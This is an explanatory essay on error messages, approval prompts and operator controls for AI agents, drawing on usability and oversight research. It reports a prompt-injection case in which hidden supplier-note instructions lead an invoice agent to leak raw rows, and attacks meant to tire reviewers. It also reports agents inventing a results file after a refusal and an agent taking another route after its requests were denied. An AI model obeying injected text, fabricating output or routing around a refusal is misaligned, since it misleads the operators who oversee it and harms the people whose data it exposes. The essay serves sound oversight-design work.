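Much of the advice on wording goes back to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who studied messages from compilers, programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. *Human factors studies with system message styles* (Shneiderman, 1981) summarised five studies of compiler and text-editor errors, and reported that more specific, clearer and more positive messages could improve users' satisfaction and how often they corrected their mistakes. *Designing computer system messages* (Shneiderman, 1982) objected to "violent" messages such as "FATAL ERROR, RUN ABORTED", which put novices off.

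In a 1979 pilot for this work, 22 students had seven minutes to find and repair five faults in a program written in COBOL, a business programming language. Half read a real compiler's messages, such as "DANGLING ELSE OR WHEN; TREATED AS AN IMPERATIVE". The others read rewritten messages, such as "EXTRANEOUS ELSE IN PREVIOUS LINE, DELETE", and averaged 8.5 points out of 10, compared with 6.6 for the first group. The experimenters could state the exact fix because they had planted the faults, whereas a compiler has to infer what the programmer meant and may be wrong.

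Later studies tested whether more explanation would help further, with mixed results. Nienaltowski, Pedroni and Meyer (2008), in *Compiler Error Messages*, found that more detail did not necessarily make a message easier for novices to understand. The placement of the information and the structure of the message mattered more. In *Enhancing Syntax Error Messages Appears Ineffectual*, Denny, Luxton-Reilly and Carpenter (2014) gave students fuller explanations of the errors in their Java programs and found no significant benefit. But Becker (2016), in *An Effective Approach to Enhancing Compiler Error Messages*, found that students with enhanced messages made fewer errors and repeated fewer of them. The studies used different enhanced messages and different software to display them, so their results need not contradict each other. They do show that adding an explanation does not always help.

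Smith and Mosier's *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* recommends error messages that are both concise and informative. The rewritten COBOL message meets both criteria by giving the error's location and the fix in six words.

### One blocked action, four readers

Suppose a city's housing office uses an AI agent to prepare applications for rent support. For one application, the agent requests the applicant's income from another department's records service, and its tool returns "Action blocked (403)". The number is the standard web code for a request that the server understood but refused. It doesn't show whether the agent's account lacks permission in general or whether a rule protects this particular record.

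Here, the department has locked the record because the applicant is hiding from a violent former partner, and only two staff members may open it. Four people or systems need to know something about the blocked request, and each should get a different message.

| Reader | Message | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (a caseworker) | "The agent could not read the income record for application 2214 because the records service refused access. The agent changed nothing. The application is on hold, without a decision. Trying again will not help. The records desk can complete this check." | The reason for the lock; the technical details, which are behind a link |
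| Agent | "Permission denied: income record, application 2214. Retrying or changing the request will not fix this. Do not look for the figure elsewhere. Enter income as unknown, leave the application open and tell the caseworker." | The reason for the lock; the names of the staff who have access |
| Auditor | The time, the agent's version and account, the exact request and reply, the access rule that applied, the number of attempts, the messages that the other readers saw, and what happened next | The income figures; the reason for the lock, which the auditor can request separately |
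| Affected person (the applicant) | "We have not decided on your application yet because we could not confirm your income automatically. You have done nothing wrong, and your application keeps its original date. A member of staff will check your income and contact you by 14 May. To ask about this, ring the records desk." | The code; the names of internal systems; any mention of a protected file |

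The caseworker could work from the auditor's version, but she would have to search a page of details for the two facts she needs: no one has decided the application, and the records desk can help. With thirty applications to get through, she might well click "retry" instead. The caseworker's message is too short for the auditor because it does not identify the rule or show how often the agent tried.

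The reason for the lock would harm the applicant if it reached the wrong person, such as someone else who opened her letter. Neither the caseworker nor the agent needs to know the reason, and the agent might copy anything it reads into a draft letter or a request to another service. Leaving the reason out of the error message sent to the agent is safer than instructing the agent to keep it secret.

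Even a careful error message can reveal confidential information. If caseworkers see "refused access" only for people in hiding, the phrase identifies those people. The web standard lets a server answer with code 404, "not found", to conceal that a forbidden item exists. In the housing office, however, a caseworker might take "not found" to mean that the applicant has no recorded income. It would be safer to send all incomplete checks to the records desk under one neutral phrase, such as "could not be completed automatically". Caseworkers would not learn why a check had stopped, so the records desk and the auditor would need the precise reason.

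### A failure, a refusal and a lack of evidence

The agent might return no income figure for several reasons, and they call for different responses. If the records service is down, the request has failed, and the agent can try again in an hour. If a rule forbids access, the service has refused the request, and trying again won't help. The caseworker then needs to know who can authorise the check, and the applicant may need a way to object. If the service works but finds no record for last year, the evidence is missing, and someone has to look for payslips or a tax return.

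None of these situations shows that the applicant earned nothing. If the agent enters a zero, the office will decide the application using a number that nobody reported. The applicant could also mistake a refusal by the records service for a refusal of rent support, so her message should open with the fact that no one has decided her application yet.

The display in Hamilton had this kind of error. It showed "no dose" to an operator whose patient had received a huge one. "Dose not measured" would have been accurate and would have made the risk of pressing "P" clear.

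A monitor that checks an agent's work should report what it could not check. If it could not open half the files, it should report that it checked only half, not "No problems found".

### When an AI agent reads the error

When an agent's tool fails, the surrounding software adds the error text to the conversation, which the model reads to choose its next step. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) measured how much this choice depends on where the text appears. They classified errors by the right response. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct the value after an error that names a wrong one, and stop and tell the user after a denial of permission. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response, so the researchers gave no guidance for them.

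The first experiment used 720 conversations for each of six openly available models. The researchers either left the error in the tool's reply or moved it into a note in the user's part of the conversation, with or without a sentence of guidance. When the error stayed in the tool's reply without guidance, five of the six models repeated the call after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases. Moving the error into the note made the same five respond correctly to temporary and correctable faults almost every time.

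This version of the note replaced the record of the failed call, and as a result one model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept calling tools after an error it could not fix. Adding "Do not call any tool again" did not stop it in any of 60 cases. When the researchers instead placed a new message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

A second experiment, with 13 models, confirmed that keeping the failed call and adding a new message prevented this breakdown. The average advantage over deleting the call came almost entirely from two Llama models, and one other model did slightly worse. The researchers also tried the method at 30 points in real coding sessions, with one smaller and one larger model. Compared with leaving the error as it was, the new message raised each model's share of correct next steps by 34 percentage points, but only to 56% and 58%.

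Finally, Woo and colleagues built the method into the software that runs the models. On tasks with visible tool errors in one public benchmark, it raised success by 14 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. In another benchmark, it made no measurable difference. The software had to infer the type of error from the wording, and in the first benchmark it attached the right guidance to only 30% of the errors. A comparison program that was given each fault in advance scored a further 17 to 18.5 points higher. Tools should therefore report the type of failure, so that other software does not have to infer it. In an audit the researchers cite, servers that connect agents to tools flagged 18 of 21 failures but never stated a cause or a repair.

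The most important result for oversight comes from a small test in which a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the original error text, the agent wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs and must have invented the contents, since it had no data. With the added message, it reported the refusal in all 12 runs and wrote no file. To an operator, the invented files would have looked like finished work.

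These measurements have limits. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and the leading commercial systems may behave differently. The guidance told each model what to do, so the experiments partly measured how well models follow instructions rather than how well they diagnose errors. The controlled experiments also used tools that only read information. If a payment times out, the money may already have gone, and an agent that follows the advice to retry may pay twice. For such actions, the message has to start with the measured state, such as whether the payment went through, or with a statement that the state is unknown.

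An auditor also needs to know about these messages, because the added note goes into the text that the model reads but not into the ordinary conversation history. Woo and colleagues' software records in a server log each error it detects and whether it changed the conversation. Without that log, an auditor could not explain why the agent suddenly stopped.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that adds targeted reminders at the moment of decision, including recovery templates for six types of error. The report aims to share design decisions and engineering lessons. It can help someone write such templates, but a description of a design cannot show how much they improve recovery.

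### Do explanations change what people do?

A message about a refusal may also be meant to prevent further refusals. On the discussion site Reddit, volunteer moderators remove many posts but explain only some of the removals. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that explanations were associated with lower odds that a user's later posts would be removed. Explanations from automated tools did about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for an office that cannot write every message by hand.

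The study was observational, however, and moderators did not choose at random whom to write to. They may have explained removals more often to people who seemed to have made an honest mistake and would have done better even without an explanation. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules. A statistical model can adjust for differences recorded in the data, but not for a moderator's hunch about a user.

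*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) studied people who had seen explanations addressed to others. In two large Reddit communities, these bystanders went on to post more than similar users who had not seen any. This study also matched users rather than randomly assigning them, and an increase in posting does not show that bystanders followed the rules.

Some older experimental evidence comes from a different setting. *Providing Advisory Notices for UNIX Command Users* describes a program that advised people when they typed inefficient commands. In a six-week experiment with 29 people, those who received immediate advice repeated significantly fewer inefficient sequences. In another experiment, the most effective way of presenting the advice was also the most disruptive. The feedback may also have left some people with a worse opinion of the system.

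An operator whose agent keeps triggering the same rule is somewhere between the Reddit user and the UNIX user. If she learns that the rule bars salary data from outgoing email, she can remove the second sheet before the next attempt, or rename the columns to get past the filter. To find out which happens more often, an organisation could give a random half of its blocked operators the specific reason and the rest a general notice, then compare what they try next. It should not run this trial on affected people, who may have a legal right to an explanation.

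## Does asking a person to approve each action work?

An approval prompt gives the operator a chance to prevent harm, whereas an error message appears after something has gone wrong. Approval prompts also demand a lot from her, because the agent waits for each answer and may need her approval hundreds of times a day.

In most products, the model proposes a call to a tool, such as a command to run on the user's computer, and the surrounding software checks the call against stored rules before it reaches the tool. The rules can allow the call, forbid it or require a person to approve it. If approval is required, the software pauses the agent and displays the proposed call. The call runs if the person approves it; otherwise, the model receives a refusal and chooses another step. Many products also have a "don't ask again" button, which turns the person's answer into a new rule.

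Some products let people do more than approve or reject an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents uses a simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a "return of control" for others, which lets the operator change the details or add information before the action runs. Still, in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

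Approval prompts often show a command without explaining its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports involved both problems, which reinforce each other because people have little reason to keep reading prompts they can't interpret.

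### Why attention fades

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt or warning that a person has often seen and that was usually harmless. It is partly reasonable, because each harmless prompt gives the person a little more reason to skip the next one. Someone who gets 200 prompts a day and spends 20 seconds on each spends more than an hour checking them, and on most days she finds nothing.

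The best-known evidence comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. When the browser warned, almost always correctly, that a site would install malicious software or steal passwords, people continued to the site 9% to 23% of the time. Other warnings appeared when the browser could not verify a site's identity, often because of a harmless mistake in the site's setup. People clicked through 33.0% of those warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

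Repetition may explain part of this difference between the browsers. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, so Chrome users may have grown tired of it. The repetition also inflates Chrome's clickthrough rate. If a person turned back from one site and visited another nine times despite the warning, Firefox would record one clickthrough in two warnings and Chrome nine in ten for the same behaviour.

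Extra clicks did not seem to help much. Firefox required three clicks to get past its identity warning, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. In Chrome, 47% of the people who continued had decided within 1.5 seconds, while it took 3.5 seconds for 47% of those who left to decide. Akhawe and Felt point out that a fast click can still be informed, because the user may already know the site is safe.

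These browsers have changed since 2013, but the results suggest that people can take warnings seriously if they are rare and usually right. An agent's approval prompts are frequent and mostly about harmless actions, which makes them more like the identity warnings.

People who review code written by agents show signs of the same decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked how often reviewers approved agents' proposed changes over time. Among reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five percentage points, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. Rising approval could mean that reviewers had correctly learned to trust a good agent. The effort they put into comments points more towards habituation, though both may contribute. The paper suggests rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

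Attackers can also take advantage of tired operators. The Singapore report cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

### What Anthropic measured

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) gives figures on how users answer the agent's approval prompts. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automated check that lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones, such as those that are destructive or irreversible.

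Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive operator approves 99.9%. The lower approval rate for plans is more interesting but hard to interpret, because a user may reject a safe plan if she prefers another approach. Still, it shows that users of the same product push back quite often when asked about something they can judge and care about.

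Researchers can test whether people notice danger by using a seeded error, a known fault placed among ordinary cases. Anthropic did this through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no real effect.

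The testers stopped 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also reports how far the two overlapped. The check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. Simple arithmetic, which is not in the announcement, gives the number that both would have stopped, and then the total for the two working together:

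143 − 6 = 137 stopped by both

137 + 800 + 6 = 943 stopped by at least one

So adding the person raises the share from 89.0% to 89.6%. This assumes that she would be just as careful with the check running, and she might well relax. On these figures, a prompt before every action adds very little once the check is in place. The calculation doesn't measure how much a person would add if the software prompted her rarely, and only for decisions where she has information it lacks.

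### How far to trust these figures

Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published the test to explain why it was making that alternative the default. The announcement also omits the list of dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. An independent team should repeat the test before anyone applies the 13.6% figure to people in general.

The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Earlier browser research shows that this can matter. In one laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt describe, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through warnings, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of 57 people continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Real developers might therefore do better than the testers,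 although people usually behave more carefully when they know someone is evaluating them.

This is unlikely to reverse the difference, because it is so large. Even if developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch only 41%.

The decline during a session is less certain. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before the swap may have been the ones who click quickly, and they might have missed the command at the start of a session too. Habituation is still the most natural explanation, and the browser and code-review evidence makes it more plausible.

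The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused every command would score 100% without being useful. A full comparison would also count the harmless commands that each side refused, because human correction reduces error only when it stops more bad actions than good ones.

Anthropic also offers some evidence from real work. A model graded the harm in sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

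The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Although people missed most of the danger in the test, a developer examining one change to a live database is in a different position from a tester answering her sixtieth prompt.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The figures above, however, cover only Claude Code, where most users can presumably read a shell command. Someone who uses an agent for email and travel may be worse at judging technical prompts but better at spotting a message they would never send.

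### An approval that looks harmless

Even an attentive operator can make the wrong decision if the danger isn't in the action she sees. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), an agent has the job of checking a company's invoices from its suppliers, and the user wants the outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

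The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send email, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is forbidden only because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier. A full log would show this, but the operator would have to find the relevant line and connect it to the attachment and her original instruction.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes the connection for her. It follows four principles:

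- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes "summary totals only" exactly, so the operator doesn't have to rely on her memory of what she asked for.
- **Bind the approval to the exact action.** The screen shows the actual tool, file and recipient. If any of these change after she approves, the software checks again.
- **Put the consequence together.** One statement above the buttons explains that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the operator still has to judge it.
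- **Keep every claim checkable.** She can open the recorded events behind the statement, and missing evidence appears as missing.

The information comes from a monitor that records what the agent did and which files it used to make others. The monitor doesn't rely on the agent's own account, which can be wrong, as the evidence on traces showed.

To test the design, the researchers assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each. Every participant answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in total. The chronological log and the ledger contained the same facts, so any difference in results between them should come from how the facts were organised.

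| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The description plus the precise details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The details, the user's instruction and every recorded event | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
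| Consent ledger | The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. People shown a conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They had only 12 requests to answer and were presumably still paying attention, so habituation can't be the whole problem.

### Why the last step is uncertain

Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. Each group had only 20 people, who answered six unsafe requests each. The average participant approved about two of the six with the log and one and a half with the ledger, so two or three unusually trusting people in the log group could have produced much of the difference.

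Hossain and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and between scenarios. They estimated that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The best estimate is a useful reduction, but the data are also consistent with no effect or a slight increase. The analysis was exploratory because the researchers had not registered a plan for it in advance.

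The ledger did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and a small diagram of how one file led to the next might work better. The researchers also want to test what happens when the statement is wrong, since a clear but false summary could persuade an operator to approve a request she would have questioned after reading a log.

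The improvement in safety had a cost. People refused more harmless requests as they saw more information, and with the ledger they took twice as long as with a conventional prompt. This matters more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare. Imagine 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe, and suppose that people behave as they did in the experiment. The study's rates would then give roughly these results:

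| | Conventional prompt | Consent ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 82 | 140 |
| Time spent deciding | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

The ledger would prevent about three unsafe actions, but it would also cause nearly 60 more mistaken refusals and take more than four extra hours. This could be well worth it if the unsafe actions leak customers' invoices, but not at all if they create an untidy folder. People would probably also grow less attentive over 1,000 requests, so the real benefit might be smaller. A detailed screen is therefore best kept for actions that are worth half a minute of someone's time.

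Software can settle some of the other cases. When the researchers let their monitor block actions by itself, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless runs instead of 104. They suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence and explaining what is missing.

### When to ask

An operator can also check an agent's work at a few points during a task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026, first published in October 2025) treat this as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?*. In their study of eight people supervising agents, participants typically checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they searched the steps for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

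Errors accumulate quickly in long tasks. In the researchers' shopping example, the agent has an 87.5% chance of getting each of eight steps right. The chance that it gets all of them right is 0.875⁸, or about 34%. To choose when to ask, their model estimates the time that each possible check would cost or save:

expected time = time to check + (chance of no error × time for the remaining steps) + (chance of an error × time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish)

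It calculates this for every place where the first error might occur, working backwards from the end of the task, and picks the schedule with the lowest total.

Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds per step on an eight-step task and makes a mistake at step 2. If the operator checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If she checks after step 4, it has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake is at step 7 instead, the agent has to redo two steps whether or not she checks after step 4.

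In an experiment with 48 people, checks during the task reduced the average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%) compared with a single check at the end. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check during the task took 38% less time than a check at the end because people had fewer steps to consider, and 81% of participants preferred the checks during the task.

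This experiment supports asking people to check the agent's early work, when a misunderstanding can still spread. It doesn't show how well they would stay alert over months. Six of the seven runs each participant supervised contained an error, so checking was nearly always worthwhile. It also didn't compare the schedule with asking people to approve every action.

The larger limitation for oversight is that the model measures only time. It assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, but a sent email can't be undone. The schedule that takes the least time might place the check just after the email goes out. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

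Practitioners already sort actions in roughly this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who use agents in software work and a survey of another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Almost all (98%) were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment.

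These results are self-reported. Nearly half of the participants said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic test, although that test had different participants and tasks. A third admitted becoming less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

The interviews also suggest that the type of action is too crude a guide to when a tool should ask for approval. Deleting a file matters little if a backup exists, so the researchers recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action, and how. Reading a file can also be serious, and 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A tool that asks about every deletion but lets the agent read anything would interrupt people over temporary files and let the agent open payroll records without approval.

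### What to put in one approval

A single approval can cover several actions if they are alike and the operator can see all of them. Suppose the purchasing employee's agent is about to send the same letter to 40 suppliers. If the tool prompted her 40 times, she might click without reading. One prompt could show the letter once, list the recipients and attachments, and put any address that isn't in the supplier records at the top. Her approval should cover only what the prompt showed, so the tool should ask again if the agent adds a recipient or changes an attachment.

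A broad permission is riskier because it covers actions that nobody has thought of yet. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permission allowed. A bundled approval should therefore cover only what the task needs, such as one project folder for one afternoon, even when a wider permission would be more convenient.

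Asking the user to approve a plan is another way to bundle approvals. The rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people do engage with them, and correcting a plan takes less effort than correcting the work that follows from it. But a plan can leave out an important detail, like the salaries on the spreadsheet's second sheet, so the tool still needs to check that the final action matches what the user approved.

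Users can also set general rules in advance, which might reduce prompts while keeping them in control. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

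One group approved or denied every action. A second group answered only the ten requests that a model forwarded to them, which included all seven unnecessary ones. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Approach | Unnecessary actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time, including setting rules |
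|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model decides what to ask | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules had far fewer prompts than people asked to approve every action, but they blocked less. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions. Perhaps they felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't confirm this.

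The comparison calls for caution. Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group that set rules, so assignment was not fully random. The difference between that group and the group with the model was also no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. "Unnecessary" actions aren't always harmful, either. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful.

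The "never" rules did work, blocking 31 unnecessary actions without asking anyone, whereas "allow" rules let 15 through. If someone is sure that an agent should never read her private messages, a fixed rule protects her better than reviewing each request, because it doesn't depend on how busy she is when the request arrives.

A tool should be much slower to turn repeated approvals into a permanent "allow". In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, some people said they approved requests because they were tired or had a deadline, and one said they stopped caring because the requests all looked similar. If software treats these approvals as a preference, it will give an agent the most freedom where its operator has stopped checking requests.

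Agents also have to interpret refusals. One practitioner denied several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. Users often want the agent to find an alternative, for example when it can finish a task without a password file, but sometimes they object to the goal itself. A prompt could therefore offer two kinds of refusal, such as "don't open this file" and "don't do anything that needs my password".

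## Which controls does an operator need?

An operator can allow or refuse an action only just before it runs. She may also need to limit the agent before it starts, or to reverse something it did last week.

A museum might use an agent to move 12,000 scanned records from an old server to a new online archive. For each record, the agent copies the file, deletes the original and then updates the link in the museum's catalogue. The archivist overseeing the work might use seven controls, listed here roughly in the order they take effect.

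| Control | What she must know | How fast it must work | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Which folders the task needs, and what could go wrong in them | Before the run, so there is no hurry | An agent that may stall when it reaches a limit |
| Edit the plan | What the agent intends to do, and in what order | Before the first step that the change affects | A new plan, with no files changed yet |
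| Pause | Only that something may be wrong | Before the next harmful step, often within seconds | A half-finished job that can resume |
| Take over | Where the agent has got to, and how to do the work by hand | Within the time that the job can safely wait | Files that partly differ from the agent's record of them |
| Correct an output | What the right result is | Before anyone relies on the wrong one | One right result, with the cause of the error still there |
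| Undo | What the agent changed, and what other people have done since | Before backups expire or others build on the change | The earlier state, as far as anyone can restore it |
| Stop the system | What the stop will interrupt | At once, or at the next safe point | No further actions, and possibly a half-finished job |

Limits keep working while the archivist is at lunch, but she has to think of them beforehand. For example, she has to anticipate that the agent might delete something outside the scans folder in order to bar it from doing so.

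An operator should be able to pause a run while knowing very little about the problem, because she will often pause to find out what is wrong. Pausing also has to lose little work. If resuming means starting again from the first record, she will be tempted to let a doubtful run continue.

When the operator takes over a job, the tool must keep the agent from editing the same files. The agent must reread those files when the operator hands the job back.

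When an operator corrects a result, the tool should help her find similar cases. If the agent has dated a 1926 photograph to 1962, for example, she can fix that date, but whatever misled the agent may have affected hundreds of other records.

Undoing an action often means taking a new one, which may not restore the earlier state. An operator can restore a deleted file, but she can't take back a private record that visitors have already downloaded from an archive. The tool should show what its "Undo" button can't restore before she relies on it.

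### Stopping halfway

Suppose the archivist stops the agent after 5,000 records, when it has deleted the next original but not yet updated the catalogue. The copy is safe in the new archive, but the catalogue still links to the deleted original. The other 6,999 records are still on the old server, so the museum now has two partial archives, and a colleague with a new scan has to guess where to put it. Either finishing the job or reversing it would leave one complete archive.

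The archivist should still stop the agent immediately if it is damaging the copies, because each further record it processes adds to the loss. She therefore needs to know what kind of fault has occurred, or at least whether letting the agent continue would make it worse.

Money transfers have the same problem. If a program takes £800 from one account and stops before adding it to the other, the money is in neither. Databases avoid this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. An agent that works across several organisations' services usually has no such protection, so its designers have to create safe stopping points. The museum's tool could offer "Stop after this record" alongside "Stop now", and show what each would leave behind. The designers could also have the agent update the link before it deletes the original, so that a badly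 timed stop would leave a spare copy instead of a broken link.

Industrial plants also have to choose between shutting a process down and stabilising it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, recommended automatic shut-down where it is simple and cheap, but noted that some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, need stabilising instead. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. The EU's AI Act likewise refers to a halt in a safe state, but cutting an agent off with a stop button does not guarantee that state.

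### Does automation have to reduce control?

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation that is still widely cited. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, as with an approval prompt. At level 6, she has a limited time to veto it. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs her, and at level 10 it ignores her. Each higher level shifts control from the person to the machine, as in the six levels of driving automation from SAE, the US engineering society.

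In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions rather than a trade-off, so a system can be high on both. A phone camera, for instance, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer can preview the picture and tap the screen to change the focus.

His most detailed example is a device that gives morphine to hospital patients.

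| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low human control** | A drip gives a fixed dose | Sensors and software choose the dose, but cannot measure how much pain the patient feels |
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lock prevents another dose for 6 to 10 minutes | The patient squeezes a trigger, software adjusts the dose to the patient and prevents overdoses, and hospital staff monitor the pumps |

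The last design lets the patient act on what only the patient can feel, and leaves the calculation to the software. A design can give too much control to either the software or the person. Shneiderman blames excessive automation for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which pilots had not been trained to override a system that the manual did not mention. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which is why aircraft have locks that prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls these risks "over-automation" and "over-control".

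The older kind of scale is still useful for describing who may do what. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), for example, defines each level by the set of actions that the automation may control. The trade-off does exist for any single action, because if the agent sends an email before the operator has answered, she did not decide whether to send it. Shneiderman's claim is more convincing for a whole task, where a person can determine the result without deciding every step.

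### An agent faster than its operator

A shop has overcharged 600 customers, and an agent refunds them at a rate of one per second. The operator needs ten seconds to read each refund, so she has read only 60 by the time the agent finishes. If she had to approve every refund, the job would take 100 minutes instead of ten, which would remove much of the benefit of automation.

An operator whose agent issues a batch of refunds in a second can still have a good deal of control if the designers put controls before and after that step. She could set a maximum refund, check the first 20 refunds before the rest go ahead, and have the bank hold the payments for a day so that she can cancel any that look wrong. The hold matters most here because it gives her time to act after the agent has finished.

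Without the hold, the agent belongs with airbags and pacemakers, which Shneiderman classes as high in automation and low in human control. Nobody has time to intervene in these, so he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He also discusses the "flash crashes" in which trading algorithms lost billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers could often repair the damage because they had adequate logs of the trades, but someone also needed the authority to cancel trades.

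An operator can therefore keep a high level of control over a fast, highly automated agent if its actions can be delayed or reversed. If an action is instant and irreversible, she can control it only through limits she set beforehand. Shneiderman accepts exceptions like this and says that designers should "often, but not always" aim for high levels of both automation and control.

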